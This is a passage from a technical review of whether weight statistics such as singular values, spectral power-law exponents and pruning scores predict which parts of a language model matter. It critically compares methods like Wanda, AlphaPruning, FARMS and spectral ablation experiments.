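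Some inputs to a layer can be much larger than others. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, recount an earlier finding that in language models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few entries of the hidden vectors are about 100 times larger than typical ones. A weight that multiplies such an entry can have the same effect as a weight 100 times larger that multiplies a typical entry.

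Singular values can still rank directions correctly when the conditions are not fully met, but they are more reliable for coarse comparisons than for fine ones. A direction with a singular value of 10 matters more than one with a singular value of 1 unless the product of the other two factors is more than 100 times larger for the second. In a matrix with hundreds of singular values, however, neighbouring values are usually close, so small differences in the other factors can change their order.

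Comparisons between layers are harder. Thoma and colleagues note that losing 10% of the spectral energy may have a different effect in a feed-forward matrix than in an attention matrix, even though the spectra already include the input and output terms. They therefore compress each layer once, on its own, measure how much the model's predictions change, and rescale that layer's scores to match. They also correct for depth, because errors in early layers grow on the way to the output.

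Because importance depends on the data, no weight statistic can match it on every dataset. For example, a direction that responds only to French text would have a large second moment on French novels and one close to zero on English novels, but the weights, and every statistic computed from them, would be the same for both. At most, a weight statistic could predict importance on data that resembles the training data.

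### Different weights, same behaviour

Statistics of a single matrix have another problem: very different matrices can produce exactly the same behaviour. Take any invertible matrix $P$ and replace a head's query and key matrices with

$$W_Q' = P\,W_Q, \qquad W_K' = (P^{-1})^{\top} W_K.$$

The two changes cancel in the product, so $W_Q'^{\top} W_K' = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and the head attends exactly as before, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves. The value and output matrices allow the same kind of change. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a converse for grouped-query attention, where several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Under certain conditions on the matrices, any two sets of weights that make the layer behave the same way differ only by such changes and by the order of the heads.

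Scalar rescaling, such as doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$, leaves shape metrics such as stable rank alone, but a general $P$ changes them too. For example, take

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices start with a stable rank of 1.11. After the change, $W_Q'$ has singular values 1 and 1, $W_K'$ has 3 and 3, and both stable ranks are 2. The product has singular values 3 and 3 before and after the change. A suitable $P$ can give a full-rank query matrix any positive singular values.

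| Statistic | After scalar rescaling | After a general invertible change |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ | Changes | Changes |
| Norm of $W_Q$ times norm of $W_K$ | Same | Changes |
| Stable rank or participation ratio of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ | Same | Changes |
| Ordinary rank of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ | Same | Same |
| Any statistic of the QK operator | Same | Same |

Li checked this numerically with random invertible changes. The eigenvalues of the QK operator stayed the same to about 14 decimal places, while the column norms of the separate matrices changed.

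Some architectures allow fewer changes. Many models, including Llama-3-8B, use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026), this restricts the general change for queries and keys but still allows scalar rescaling, and it doesn't affect the value and output matrices. In a SwiGLU feed-forward layer, multiplying a neuron's up row by a positive number and dividing its down column by the same number leaves the layer's behaviour unchanged. The norm of either vector is therefore arbitrary, but the rescaling preserves the product of the two norms. The gate row can't be rescaled this way because the SiLU function's output isn't proportional to its input.

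How much this matters in practice depends on how the model was trained and processed afterward. Kim examined eight public models and found that balancing the norms of paired matrices took scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so training had left only a mild scalar imbalance. Some compression tools can create much larger imbalances because they move scale from one matrix to another before reducing numerical precision.

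Importance scores that use data can have the same problem. Doubling a query matrix, with the key matrix halved to compensate, halves the gradient of the loss with respect to the query matrix. Kim could therefore change how heads ranked by raw gradient norm without changing any predictions. In the most extreme of 14 tests, Kim used gradient norm to prune 22 heads from each of two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions. The two pruned sets differed in four heads. One pruned model then scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is close to chance. Scalar rescaling cancels out when each weight is multiplied by its gradient, or when activations are multiplied by their gradients, as in attribution patching.

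Even the QK operator depends partly on arbitrary choices. A normalisation layer multiplies each entry of the stream vector by a learned gain before it reaches the head. Halving one gain and doubling the weights applied to that entry changes the operator but not the network's behaviour. Li therefore multiplied the gains into the query and key matrices before computing any statistics. The resulting statistics still failed to predict ablation damage, so removing the dependence on arbitrary choices is only a minimum requirement.

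### Why training might align weights with data

Singular values could still rank directions correctly if large ones tended to coincide with strong inputs and sensitive outputs. The way weights are trained gives some reason to expect this. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $x$ is the input to $W$ and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient, so training adds terms to $W$ whose input directions occur in the data and whose output directions affect the loss. If a direction recurs often, its singular value can grow large. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) found that unusual singular directions overlap with common activation directions in several types of matrix, though hardly at all in attention-output matrices.

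Weights can also be small where inputs are large, since $0.01 \times 100$ contributes as much as $1 \times 1$. A large connection can go unused if no input points along it. The gradient argument makes alignment plausible, but it doesn't establish how strong the alignment is or whether it holds for every type of matrix.

Statistics that combine several matrices may predict importance better than statistics of a single matrix $W$. For a given text, the earlier layers' weights determine which inputs reach $W$, and the later layers' weights determine how $W$'s output affects the prediction. A statistic of all the weights is therefore missing only the text, while a statistic of $W$ alone is also missing the other weights.

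### Pruning scores that add the missing terms

Engineers who prune networks have used scores with these terms for decades. Optimal Brain Damage, from 1989, starts from the assumption that training has brought the loss close to a minimum. The slope of the loss is then about zero, so the leading effect of removing a weight $w_i$ comes from the curvature. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the score is

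$$\tfrac12\, H_{ii}\, w_i^2 .$$

For a weight $w_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$ of a linear layer, $H_{ii}$ is approximately $\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2 x_j^2]$. This averages the product of the input and output terms, which avoids the problem with averaging them separately. The assumption of zero slope holds at best for the average training loss, so a researcher who cares about one particular behaviour usually can't ignore the slope. Attribution patching uses only the slope.

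Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1992, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the one it removes. Its score for removing weight $w_i$ is $w_i^2 / (2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$. Suppose two inputs are nearly copies of each other, so that $H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and the first weight is 1. Optimal Brain Damage gives the first weight a score of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the second weight by 0.9 and gives the first a score of 0.095. Ablation leaves the other weights unchanged, so a low Optimal Brain Surgeon score doesn't mean that ablation will do little damage.

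Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, apply the same method to singular values instead of individual weights. If the matrix of second derivatives is the identity, their score reduces to $\sigma_i^2/2$, and ranking by singular value is correct. They tested the method on models that *SVD-LLM* had compressed. With 70% of the parameters removed from OPT-6.7B, another older Meta model, adjusting the remaining singular values cut perplexity from 945 to 47.3. Also using the new score to choose which values to remove lowered it only to 46.4, so a better ranking added little once the input term was in place. To save computing time, they considered only part of each spectrum when choosing, which may have limited the benefit.

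Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, is much simpler. It multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of the input that the weight reads:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2 .$$

The square of Sun and colleagues' pruning score is, apart from a constant, the removal formula for a single weight. They also derive the score by ignoring correlations between inputs in a version of Optimal Brain Surgeon that measures error at the layer's own output.

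| Score | Input term | Output term | Adjusts other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | No | No | No |
| Wanda | Yes | No | No |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output. The missing output term is then the same for every weight in the group and can't affect the ranking. By the same logic, weight magnitude should work best among weights that read the same input, where the input term is constant. Sun and colleagues tested all of these groupings by removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B, and the perplexities fit this account:

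| Score | Compared across the whole layer | Within the same output | Within the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

Magnitude and Wanda rank weights that share an input identically, so their results within those groups are equal. Grouping also forces the method to remove the same fraction of weights from every group, which may explain part of the improvement. In image classifiers, comparing weights within the same output had no similar advantage. Still, the results suggest that weight statistics should do better among components that share their inputs. Attention heads in one layer only partly share their inputs, since they read the same vectors but along different directions.

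Estimating the input term also takes little data. Wanda normally uses 128 text sequences to measure the input norms. With just one sequence, LLaMA-7B pruned by Wanda had a perplexity of 7.66, compared with 17.29 when pruned by weight magnitude, which uses no data.

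## Heavy-tailed spectra and the importance of layers

Pruning a model requires deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, as well as which ones. Wanda doesn't specify how many, and it is normally used to remove the same fraction from every layer. The best-known method for choosing each layer's fraction from the weights alone uses the shape of the layer's spectrum, measured by a power-law exponent. This exponent comes from a theory about how well a network has been trained.

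### The power-law exponent

Martin and Mahoney set out this theory, called heavy-tailed self-regularization, in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They compute the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^{\top}W$ for each weight matrix, which are its squared singular values, and plot them as a histogram. In a matrix of independent random numbers, which is how training usually starts, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. In a trained matrix, some of them usually spread far above the rest, and the upper part of the histogram roughly follows a power law:

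$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} < \lambda < \lambda_{\max}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. Doubling $\lambda$ divides the density by 4 if $\alpha = 2$ and by 16 if $\alpha = 4$. A small exponent therefore means a heavy tail, with more eigenvalues far above the typical size.

According to the theory, a heavy tail is a sign of good training because learning creates correlations between weights, which enlarge some eigenvalues. A layer that has learned little still resembles its random starting point and has a large exponent. In the usual reading, given in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), exponents from 2 to 4 indicate a well-trained layer, larger ones an undertrained layer and smaller ones overfitting. The cut-offs vary, and *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) counts every layer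 with an exponent below 6 as heavy-tailed.

These categories separate layers only coarsely. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), Martin and Mahoney fitted exponents to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 kinds of network. Between 70% and 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4, and another 10% to 20% were below 2.

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) points out that heavy tails could come from individual weights with extreme values, as well as from correlations between weights. For example, one enormous entry in an otherwise random matrix can produce an enormous eigenvalue. A small exponent is therefore consistent with learning but doesn't prove it.

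A common way to calculate the exponent is the Hill estimator. With the eigenvalues sorted so that $\lambda_1 \le \dots \le \lambda_n$, it uses the $k$ largest:

$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1} / \lambda_{n-k}\right)}.$$

Suppose the six largest eigenvalues are 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2. With $k = 3$, the formula divides 8, 7 and 6 by the next eigenvalue, 4. The logarithms of the three ratios add up to 1.66, so the exponent is $1 + 3/1.66 = 2.81$. Like other shape metrics, the exponent doesn't change if the matrix is multiplied by ten, because the formula uses only ratios.

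### Predicting the quality of whole models

Researchers first used the exponent to compare whole models. Martin and Mahoney reported that models with smaller exponents tended to perform better on new data. They later combined shape and scale in a metric called AlphaHat, which multiplies each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results. AlphaHat correlated with quality across hundreds of public models. To find out why, Martin and Mahoney studied about 150 image classifiers from a 2020 contest on predicting how well networks generalise. The classifiers came in groups, and those within a group had the same depth but different training settings, such as batch size.

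In every group, models with smaller average exponents tended to be more accurate. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation similar to Spearman's, ranged from −0.10 to −0.87. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled all the groups in the second of the contest's two tasks, the trend reversed, and models with larger exponents were more accurate. A reversal of this kind is called Simpson's paradox. Four invented models are enough to produce one:

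| Model | Layers | Average exponent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3.0 | 80% |
| B | 7 | 3.5 | 75% |
| C | 13 | 4.5 | 90% |
| D | 13 | 5.0 | 85% |

At each depth, the model with the smaller exponent is more accurate. Across all four models, however, the Spearman correlation between exponent and accuracy is $+0.6$, because the deeper models have larger exponents and are also more accurate.

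The spectral norm showed the opposite pattern in the second task. Larger norms were associated with higher accuracy within each group but lower accuracy across the pooled models. The paradox disappeared with AlphaHat, which combines the two statistics. In the first task, however, AlphaHat was nearly useless within groups. Its correlation with accuracy was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six groups, and in the sixth it was 0.70, in the wrong direction.

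Changes to a model's architecture can also make the exponent misleading. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* compares ordinary transformers with versions that bound activations instead of normalising them. In one comparison, 92.2% of the layers in the altered model had exponents below 6, against 63.6% in the ordinary one, yet the altered model's validation loss was 27.9% higher. At the smallest size, the altered model had a lower average exponent (2.76 against 4.18) but a smaller share of layers below 6 (65.3% against 87.8%), so the two summaries ranked the models differently.

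### From exponents to a pruned model

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, used exponents to compare layers within one model. They assume that well-trained layers contain more of what the model has learned, so pruning should remove less from them. Their "layer" is a whole transformer block, with its attention and feed-forward matrices together. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the Hill exponent of every weight matrix, with $\lambda_{\min}$ at the peak of the matrix's histogram.
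2. Average the exponents of all matrices in block $i$ to get a score $q_i$.
3. Convert each score into a sparsity, the fraction of weights to remove.
4. Remove that fraction from each block with an existing pruning method.

The third step places each block on a scale $t_i$ that runs evenly from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and then uses a straight line:

$$\text{sparsity}_i = \eta\,(1 - \tau + 2\tau\, t_i).$$

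The setting $\tau$ controls how unequal the sparsities are, and $\eta$ rescales them to reach the overall target. Suppose three blocks of equal size have scores of 2, 3 and 4, the target is 70% and $\tau = 0.3$. The bracket gives 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, so $\eta$ is 0.7 and the sparsities are 49%, 70% and 91%. The sparsities depend only on where each block's score falls between the lowest and highest scores. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 would therefore give the same sparsities, although by the usual reading all three blocks would be undertrained.

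Lu and colleagues combined this allocation with three methods for choosing which individual weights to remove: weight magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda and SparseGPT both use sample text, and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to reduce errors. Even with weight magnitude, the procedure isn't strictly data-free, because they tried four values of $\tau$ for each model and pruning method and reported the best.

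The exponents also take time to compute. For LLaMA-7B, this took 462 seconds on one graphics processor, while the pruning itself took 178 seconds with Wanda. Using eight processors cut the time for the exponents to 57 seconds.

Lu and colleagues compared statistics by removing 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights and using different scores in the second step. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 5.68 and an average accuracy of 60.08% on seven tasks.

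| Score used for allocation | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, SparseGPT | Accuracy, Wanda | Accuracy, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform) | 85.77 | 26.30 | 36.73% | 41.52% |
| Frobenius norm | 59.82 | 24.95 | 37.62% | 43.67% |
| Spectral norm | 246.84 | 29.01 | 33.15% | 41.14% |
| Entropy | 41.15 | 22.02 | 39.39% | 43.53% |
| Stable rank | 41.24 | 24.91 | 39.74% | 42.97% |
| AlphaHat | 27.60 | 20.02 | 43.57% | 43.83% |
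| Hill exponent | 23.86 | 18.54 | 44.42% | 45.48% |

The Hill exponent had the best result in every column. With weight magnitude, it cut perplexity from 48,419 to 231, though a model with perplexity that high is still badly damaged.

Lu and colleagues' conclusion that shape metrics consistently outperform scale metrics is too broad. With SparseGPT, the Frobenius norm, a scale metric, gave higher accuracy than entropy or stable rank. In DeiT-S, an image model, accuracy at 60% sparsity was 58.93% with the Frobenius norm, 50.49% with uniform pruning and 46.86% with stable rank. The comparison may also be unfair to norms. As Lu and colleagues describe the procedure, every score goes through the same formula, so a block with a larger norm loses more weights. Someone who took a large norm as a sign of importance would remove fewer weights from that block.

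The main competing method in their tests is OWL (Outlier Weighed Layerwise sparsity), which allocates sparsity according to how many unusually large activations each layer has. The following perplexities are for LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda and come from a separate table, in which the figure for uniform allocation at 70% sparsity is slightly different.

| Sparsity | Uniform | OWL | AlphaPruning |
|---|---|---|---|
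| 50% | 7.26 | 7.22 | 7.18 |
| 60% | 10.63 | 9.35 | 9.47 |
| 70% | 84.52 | 24.56 | 23.86 |
| 80% | 5,889 | 1,003 | 699 |

At 50% sparsity, the allocation hardly matters. At 70%, both unequal allocations are far better than uniform pruning, but the difference between them is small. That difference is larger in LLaMA-13B, where OWL has a perplexity of 17.17 and AlphaPruning 14.21. At 80%, all three models are close to useless.

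Fine-tuning removes most of AlphaPruning's advantage over uniform pruning. When Lu and colleagues removed 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights with SparseGPT, perplexity was 188 with uniform pruning and 82 with AlphaPruning. A short round of fine-tuning reduced these to 20.1 and 18.5.

### Matrix shape and the fitting range

The exponent depends partly on a matrix's proportions, as Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*. In suitable units, the eigenvalues of a large square matrix of random numbers range from about 0 to 4. For a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, they range from about 1 to 9. The largest is then only nine times the smallest, so the histogram is more concentrated and the exponent tends to be larger, even though both matrices are random. A standard fit can therefore make a layer with unequal dimensions,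 such as the 512-by-100 final layer of one image classifier, look undertrained when it is not.

Their solution, FARMS (Fixed-Aspect-Ratio Matrix Subsampling), cuts every matrix into overlapping blocks with the same proportions. It pools the eigenvalues of these submatrices and fits one exponent to the pool. Hu and colleagues put the new exponents into AlphaPruning and compared perplexities on LLaMA-7B:

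| Sparsity and pruning method | AlphaPruning | With FARMS |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, weight magnitude | 231.76 | 173.49 |
| 70%, Wanda | 24.30 | 22.61 |
| 70%, SparseGPT | 18.66 | 18.53 |
| 80%, Wanda | 772.20 | 504.58 |
| 80%, SparseGPT | 96.02 | 79.42 |

The gain with SparseGPT at 70% sparsity is smaller than the variation between calibration samples. The gains at 80% are larger, but they depend on the size and number of the submatrices. Hu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of size and number with SparseGPT, and perplexity ranged from 79.42 to 99.23. Two combinations did worse than the original method.

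It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting for matrix shape. Every block in LLaMA-7B has the same set of matrix shapes, so the bias from shape should affect all blocks about equally and change their order very little. Averaging over many submatrices may also help by making the estimates less noisy.

Shape matters more when comparing individual matrices. Lu and colleagues gave each matrix its own sparsity instead of one based on the block's average. With Wanda at 70% sparsity, this raised perplexity from 23.86 to 58.71. Matrix-level allocation did better only below 50% sparsity. If the exponent measured how much pruning each matrix can tolerate, finer allocation should have helped at high sparsity too. Query and key matrices had lower exponents than the other types, and some of that difference may be unrelated to the matrices' importance.

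The choice of $\lambda_{\min}$, where the tail begins, is another source of error. In the example with eigenvalues 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2, fitting the two largest gives an exponent of 5.53, and fitting the five largest gives 2.03. The same matrix would count as undertrained in the first case and well trained in the second. Real matrices have thousands of eigenvalues, so including one more or one fewer makes little difference, but where the tail is taken to begin still matters.

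Martin and Mahoney try many starting points and keep the one that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions. This works well for one layer of VGG16, an image classifier, where the best starting point is near the histogram's peak. In some of the poorer contest models, no starting point is clearly best. The exponent can therefore be least reliable in the layers it is supposed to identify as poor.

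Lu and colleagues always start the fit at the peak, so they don't need to search for a starting point. They describe their estimator as biased but less variable, which is a reasonable trade-off when only the order of the blocks matters. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, use the participation ratio in their mathematical analysis, which requires no fit or starting point. They still use fitted exponents to choose which layers to edit.

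In 2025, Hu and colleagues called AlphaPruning the state of the art for allocating sparsity between layers. However, their pruning tables compare FARMS only with AlphaPruning, not with uniform pruning or OWL, so they don't update the 2024 comparison with activation-based allocation. On the 2024 evidence, exponents are about as good as counts of outlier activations for moderate pruning and somewhat better for heavy pruning.

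### Pruning all layers and removing one

The exponent could produce a good pruning allocation without predicting importance. AlphaPruning removes some weights from every block, whereas single-layer ablation removes one entire block. Suppose removing block A raises the loss by 5 and removing block B raises it by 0.5, but pruning 80% of a block's weights raises it by only 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B, because A has many spare weights. A good allocation would then prune A more heavily, even though A is ten times as important by ablation.

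Lu and colleagues' pruning rule removes fewer weights from heavy-tailed blocks, but they found that low-rank compression, which deletes a matrix's smallest singular values, works better on LLaMA-7B when it compresses those blocks more. They suggest that heavy-tailed matrices have most of their energy in a few directions, so deleting the others does little damage. This is evidence that a small exponent, which indicates a heavy tail, doesn't simply mean that a block is important, because then both methods should spare it.

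The relation between heavy tails and pruning tolerance also reverses depending on whether one compares models or layers within a model. Lu and colleagues trained four small image classifiers and reproduced an earlier finding that models with heavier tails tolerate pruning better, but within each model, the layers with heavier tails tolerated it worse.

Depth may explain some of AlphaPruning's success. In LLaMA-7B, exponents are generally smaller in early blocks and larger in later ones, so the method mostly prunes later blocks more heavily. OWL produces a similar pattern from activations. A rule based only on a block's position might capture much of the benefit, but none of the baselines that Lu and colleagues describe tests this. Depth could also confound a correlation between exponents and ablation damage. If early blocks had smaller exponents and also mattered more, exponents and damage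 would correlate across the model even if the exponent couldn't predict which of two neighbouring blocks mattered more.

Shihab and colleagues tested whether heavy-tailed layers depend on their largest singular directions. They selected layers with exponents below 2.5 and an above-median ratio of energy in the largest directions to energy in the smallest, then deleted the top 1% of directions in those layers. This did more damage than the average of five random edits with matching spectra in all 20 combinations of four models and five reasoning tests, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. They made both kinds of edit to the same layers, so the experiment compares directions rather than layers. Testing whether layers with small exponents matter more would require making the same edit in layers with large exponents.

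The selected layers in Llama-3.1-8B were 16 to 24, in the second half of the model, whereas in LLaMA-7B the early blocks had the smallest exponents. The models are different, but the procedure may also affect which layers count as heavy-tailed, because Shihab and colleagues weight each matrix's exponent by the energy of its largest directions and apply a second selection rule.

A direct test would need a damage score for every layer. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, measured such scores in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers numbered from 0 to 29. He replaced each layer's weights with the average of the two neighbouring layers' weights and recorded the change in perplexity. The results varied enormously:

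| Layer | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | +2,737% |
| 5 | +8% |
| 10 | +9,871% |
| 11 | +63,419% |
| 12 | +6% |
| 17 | −0.6% |
| 28 | +212% |

The weight statistic in this experiment was how well a formula could predict a layer's weights from those of earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't test the power-law exponent. But its damage scores do show what any weight statistic would have to predict. Damaging one of the neighbouring layers 11 and 12 ruins the model, while damaging the other barely affects it. Across layers 1 to 28, the Spearman correlation between depth and damage is about −0.01, so an exponent that simply rose from the first layer to the last would be useless for ranking this model's layers by importance.

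The scores are rough. Wietrzykowski measured perplexity on only ten sentences, so the slight improvement from damaging layer 17 may be due to chance. Layers 0 and 29 are listed with a change of exactly 0.0%, but each has only one neighbour, so the averaging formula can't apply to them. Adding random noise to layer 29's weights raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289, so the layer is very unlikely to be redundant.

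Replacing a layer's weights with an average also differs from removing the layer. The new weights may preserve some of the layer's function, or they may produce outputs that disrupt later layers. When Wietrzykowski instead set the weights of nine supposedly redundant layers to zero, perplexity rose to about 15.5 million. A test of the exponent on this model would need to ablate each layer in more than one way, use far more text, and check whether the exponent distinguishes layer 11 from layer 12.

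## Large and small singular values within a matrix

A damage score for a whole layer doesn't show which parts of its matrices the model relies on. Within one matrix, the directions with the largest singular values are the obvious candidates, but the effect of removing a direction also depends on its inputs and on later layers. Researchers have therefore tested whether these directions matter most by deleting large and small singular values and comparing the damage.

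### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Even a matrix of random numbers has some singular values that are larger than others, so a researcher first needs to know how large they can become by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, gives the answer for large matrices whose entries are independent, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation $s$. If such a matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $m \ge n$, nearly all its singular values lie in the range

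$$s(\sqrt{m} - \sqrt{n}) \;\le\; \sigma_k \;\le\; s(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}).$$

With $s = 0.02$, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has an upper edge of $0.02 \times (64 + 64) = 2.56$ and a lower edge of 0. A 4,096-by-1,024 matrix has an upper edge of 1.92 and a lower edge of 0.64. A singular value of 5 in either matrix would be far larger than chance would produce.

Training usually starts from random matrices, which follow this law, so a singular value outside the range suggests that training moved it there. Staats and colleagues therefore treat agreement with the law as evidence of randomness and departures from it as evidence of learning. This inference isn't certain, because researchers have to estimate $s$ from the trained matrix's entries, which training has already changed.

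A weight matrix can also matter without containing any learned structure. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, but froze the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the total was gone. The ordinary network still reached 50%, but the partly frozen one fell to random guessing. Training had not changed its frozen matrices, but its later layers had learned to depend on their exact output.

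### Removing everything above the edge

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* tests the upper edge by ablation. In Mistral-7B, it zeroes every singular value above its estimate of the edge, in all four attention matrices of every layer. For comparison, it zeroes randomly chosen singular values below the estimated edge in other models, usually as many as there are above it. The tests are HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and MMLU (exam questions), where chance accuracy is about 0.25, and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), where it is about 0.50.

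| Model and matrices | Values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all four | 112,458 above | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 | 0.823 → 0.508 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all four | 186,273 below | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 | 0.790 → 0.752 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, output only | 47,676 below | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 | 0.812 → 0.797 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value only | 7,013 below | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 | 0.812 → 0.779 |

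Mistral-7B falls close to chance on every test, while LLaMA-2-7B keeps most of its accuracy on two of the three. But these are different models, and the paper doesn't report both full removals for either. The contrast on MMLU is also smaller than it looks, because LLaMA-2-7B started only 0.208 above chance and lost 0.129 of that, or 62%, compared with 95% for Mistral-7B.

A bigger problem is that the two removals take out the same number of singular values but different amounts of energy. In LLaMA-2-7B, the values above the threshold hold 79% to 88% of the energy, depending on the type of matrix. The same number of values drawn at random from below it would hold about 7% to 11%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing learned structure from that of removing roughly ten times as much energy.

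The threshold seems to be far too low. The paper estimates the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by $1 + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a random square matrix scaled so that its squared singular values range from 0 to 4, $1 + \gamma = 2$ is the midpoint of the range, but the median is only about 0.65 because the values are concentrated near zero. The estimated variance is therefore about a third of the true one, and the standard formula puts the upper edge of the range at 1.3 instead of 4.

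With that edge, about 31% of the singular values of a random square matrix would count as outliers, and they would hold about 72% of its energy. In the paper's square matrices, 33% to 39% of the values are outliers, and they hold 79% to 94% of the energy, so trained matrices differ only slightly from random ones on this measure. The Mistral-7B result is therefore better described as the effect of removing roughly the largest third of the singular values. Unsurprisingly, this ruins the model, but it is little evidence of whether the true Marchenko–Pastur edge is a useful threshold.

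The last row of the table is the most surprising. Removing 7,013 singular values from below the threshold in LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices lowered MMLU from 0.660 to 0.254, which is chance level. Removing almost seven times as many from the output matrices lowered it by only 0.054. Energy explains some of the difference, since the random draw would remove about 15% of the energy in the value matrices and 8% in the output matrices. Another likely reason is that LLaMA-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, so each deletion affects the four heads that share a block of the value matrix.

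This result shows that not everything below the threshold is noise. It doesn't show that the small singular values of value matrices matter more than the large ones, because the paper never removes the large ones from these matrices alone. The paper also doesn't average over several random draws, so an unlucky draw could explain part of the drop.

The number of outliers doesn't show which types of matrix matter most either. The paper also reports the effect of zeroing individual entries in LLaMA-3-8B that are more than four standard deviations from zero. Removing 883,337 such entries from the query matrices lowered the MMLU score by 17.2 points, while removing only 234,239 from the key matrices lowered it by 21.8. There was no comparison with removing random entries, so these figures don't show whether extreme entries matter more than others.

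### Controls that match the removed energy

The largest singular values have the most energy per direction by definition. A control drawn from the rest of the same matrix can therefore match either the number of directions removed or their energy, but not both. Shihab and colleagues get around this by using new, random directions. Their main edit deletes the top 1% of directions in the query and key matrices of selected layers, which in a head with 128 directions means two of them. If $r$ is the number deleted, the edit and its control change the matrix by

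$$\Delta W_{\text{top}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{random}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, p_k q_k^{\top},$$

where the $p_k$ are perpendicular random directions of length 1, and so are the $q_k$. The two changes have the same rank, Frobenius norm and spectral norm, so any difference in damage comes from the directions.

The random controls did less damage on average in all 20 combinations of model and task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on the five tasks was 57.9 before any edit. The falls were as follows:

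| Edit to the query and key matrices | Fall in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Delete the top 1% of directions | 22.8 |
| Delete them and add random directions with the same singular values | 7.0 |
| Add noise outside the top directions, matched for its effect on activation size and attention-score variance | 3.5 |
| Subtract random directions with the same singular values | 3.1 |
| Delete the bottom 1% of directions | 0.6 |

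Another table in the paper gives 19.5 points instead of 22.8 for the main edit, which is still far more damage than any control caused. The damage also grew with the strength of the edit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 53.9%, 46.8%, 38.6% and 32.7% as the top singular values were reduced to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their original size.

The random control changes the matrix by as much as deleting the top directions does, but the resulting matrices differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of directions hold 37.6% of the energy, so deleting them leaves 62.4%. Subtracting random directions leaves the learned ones almost intact and introduces new ones, which raises the total to about 138%. The control therefore shows that the model tolerates a large random disturbance, which isn't quite the same as tolerating the loss of other directions it already uses.

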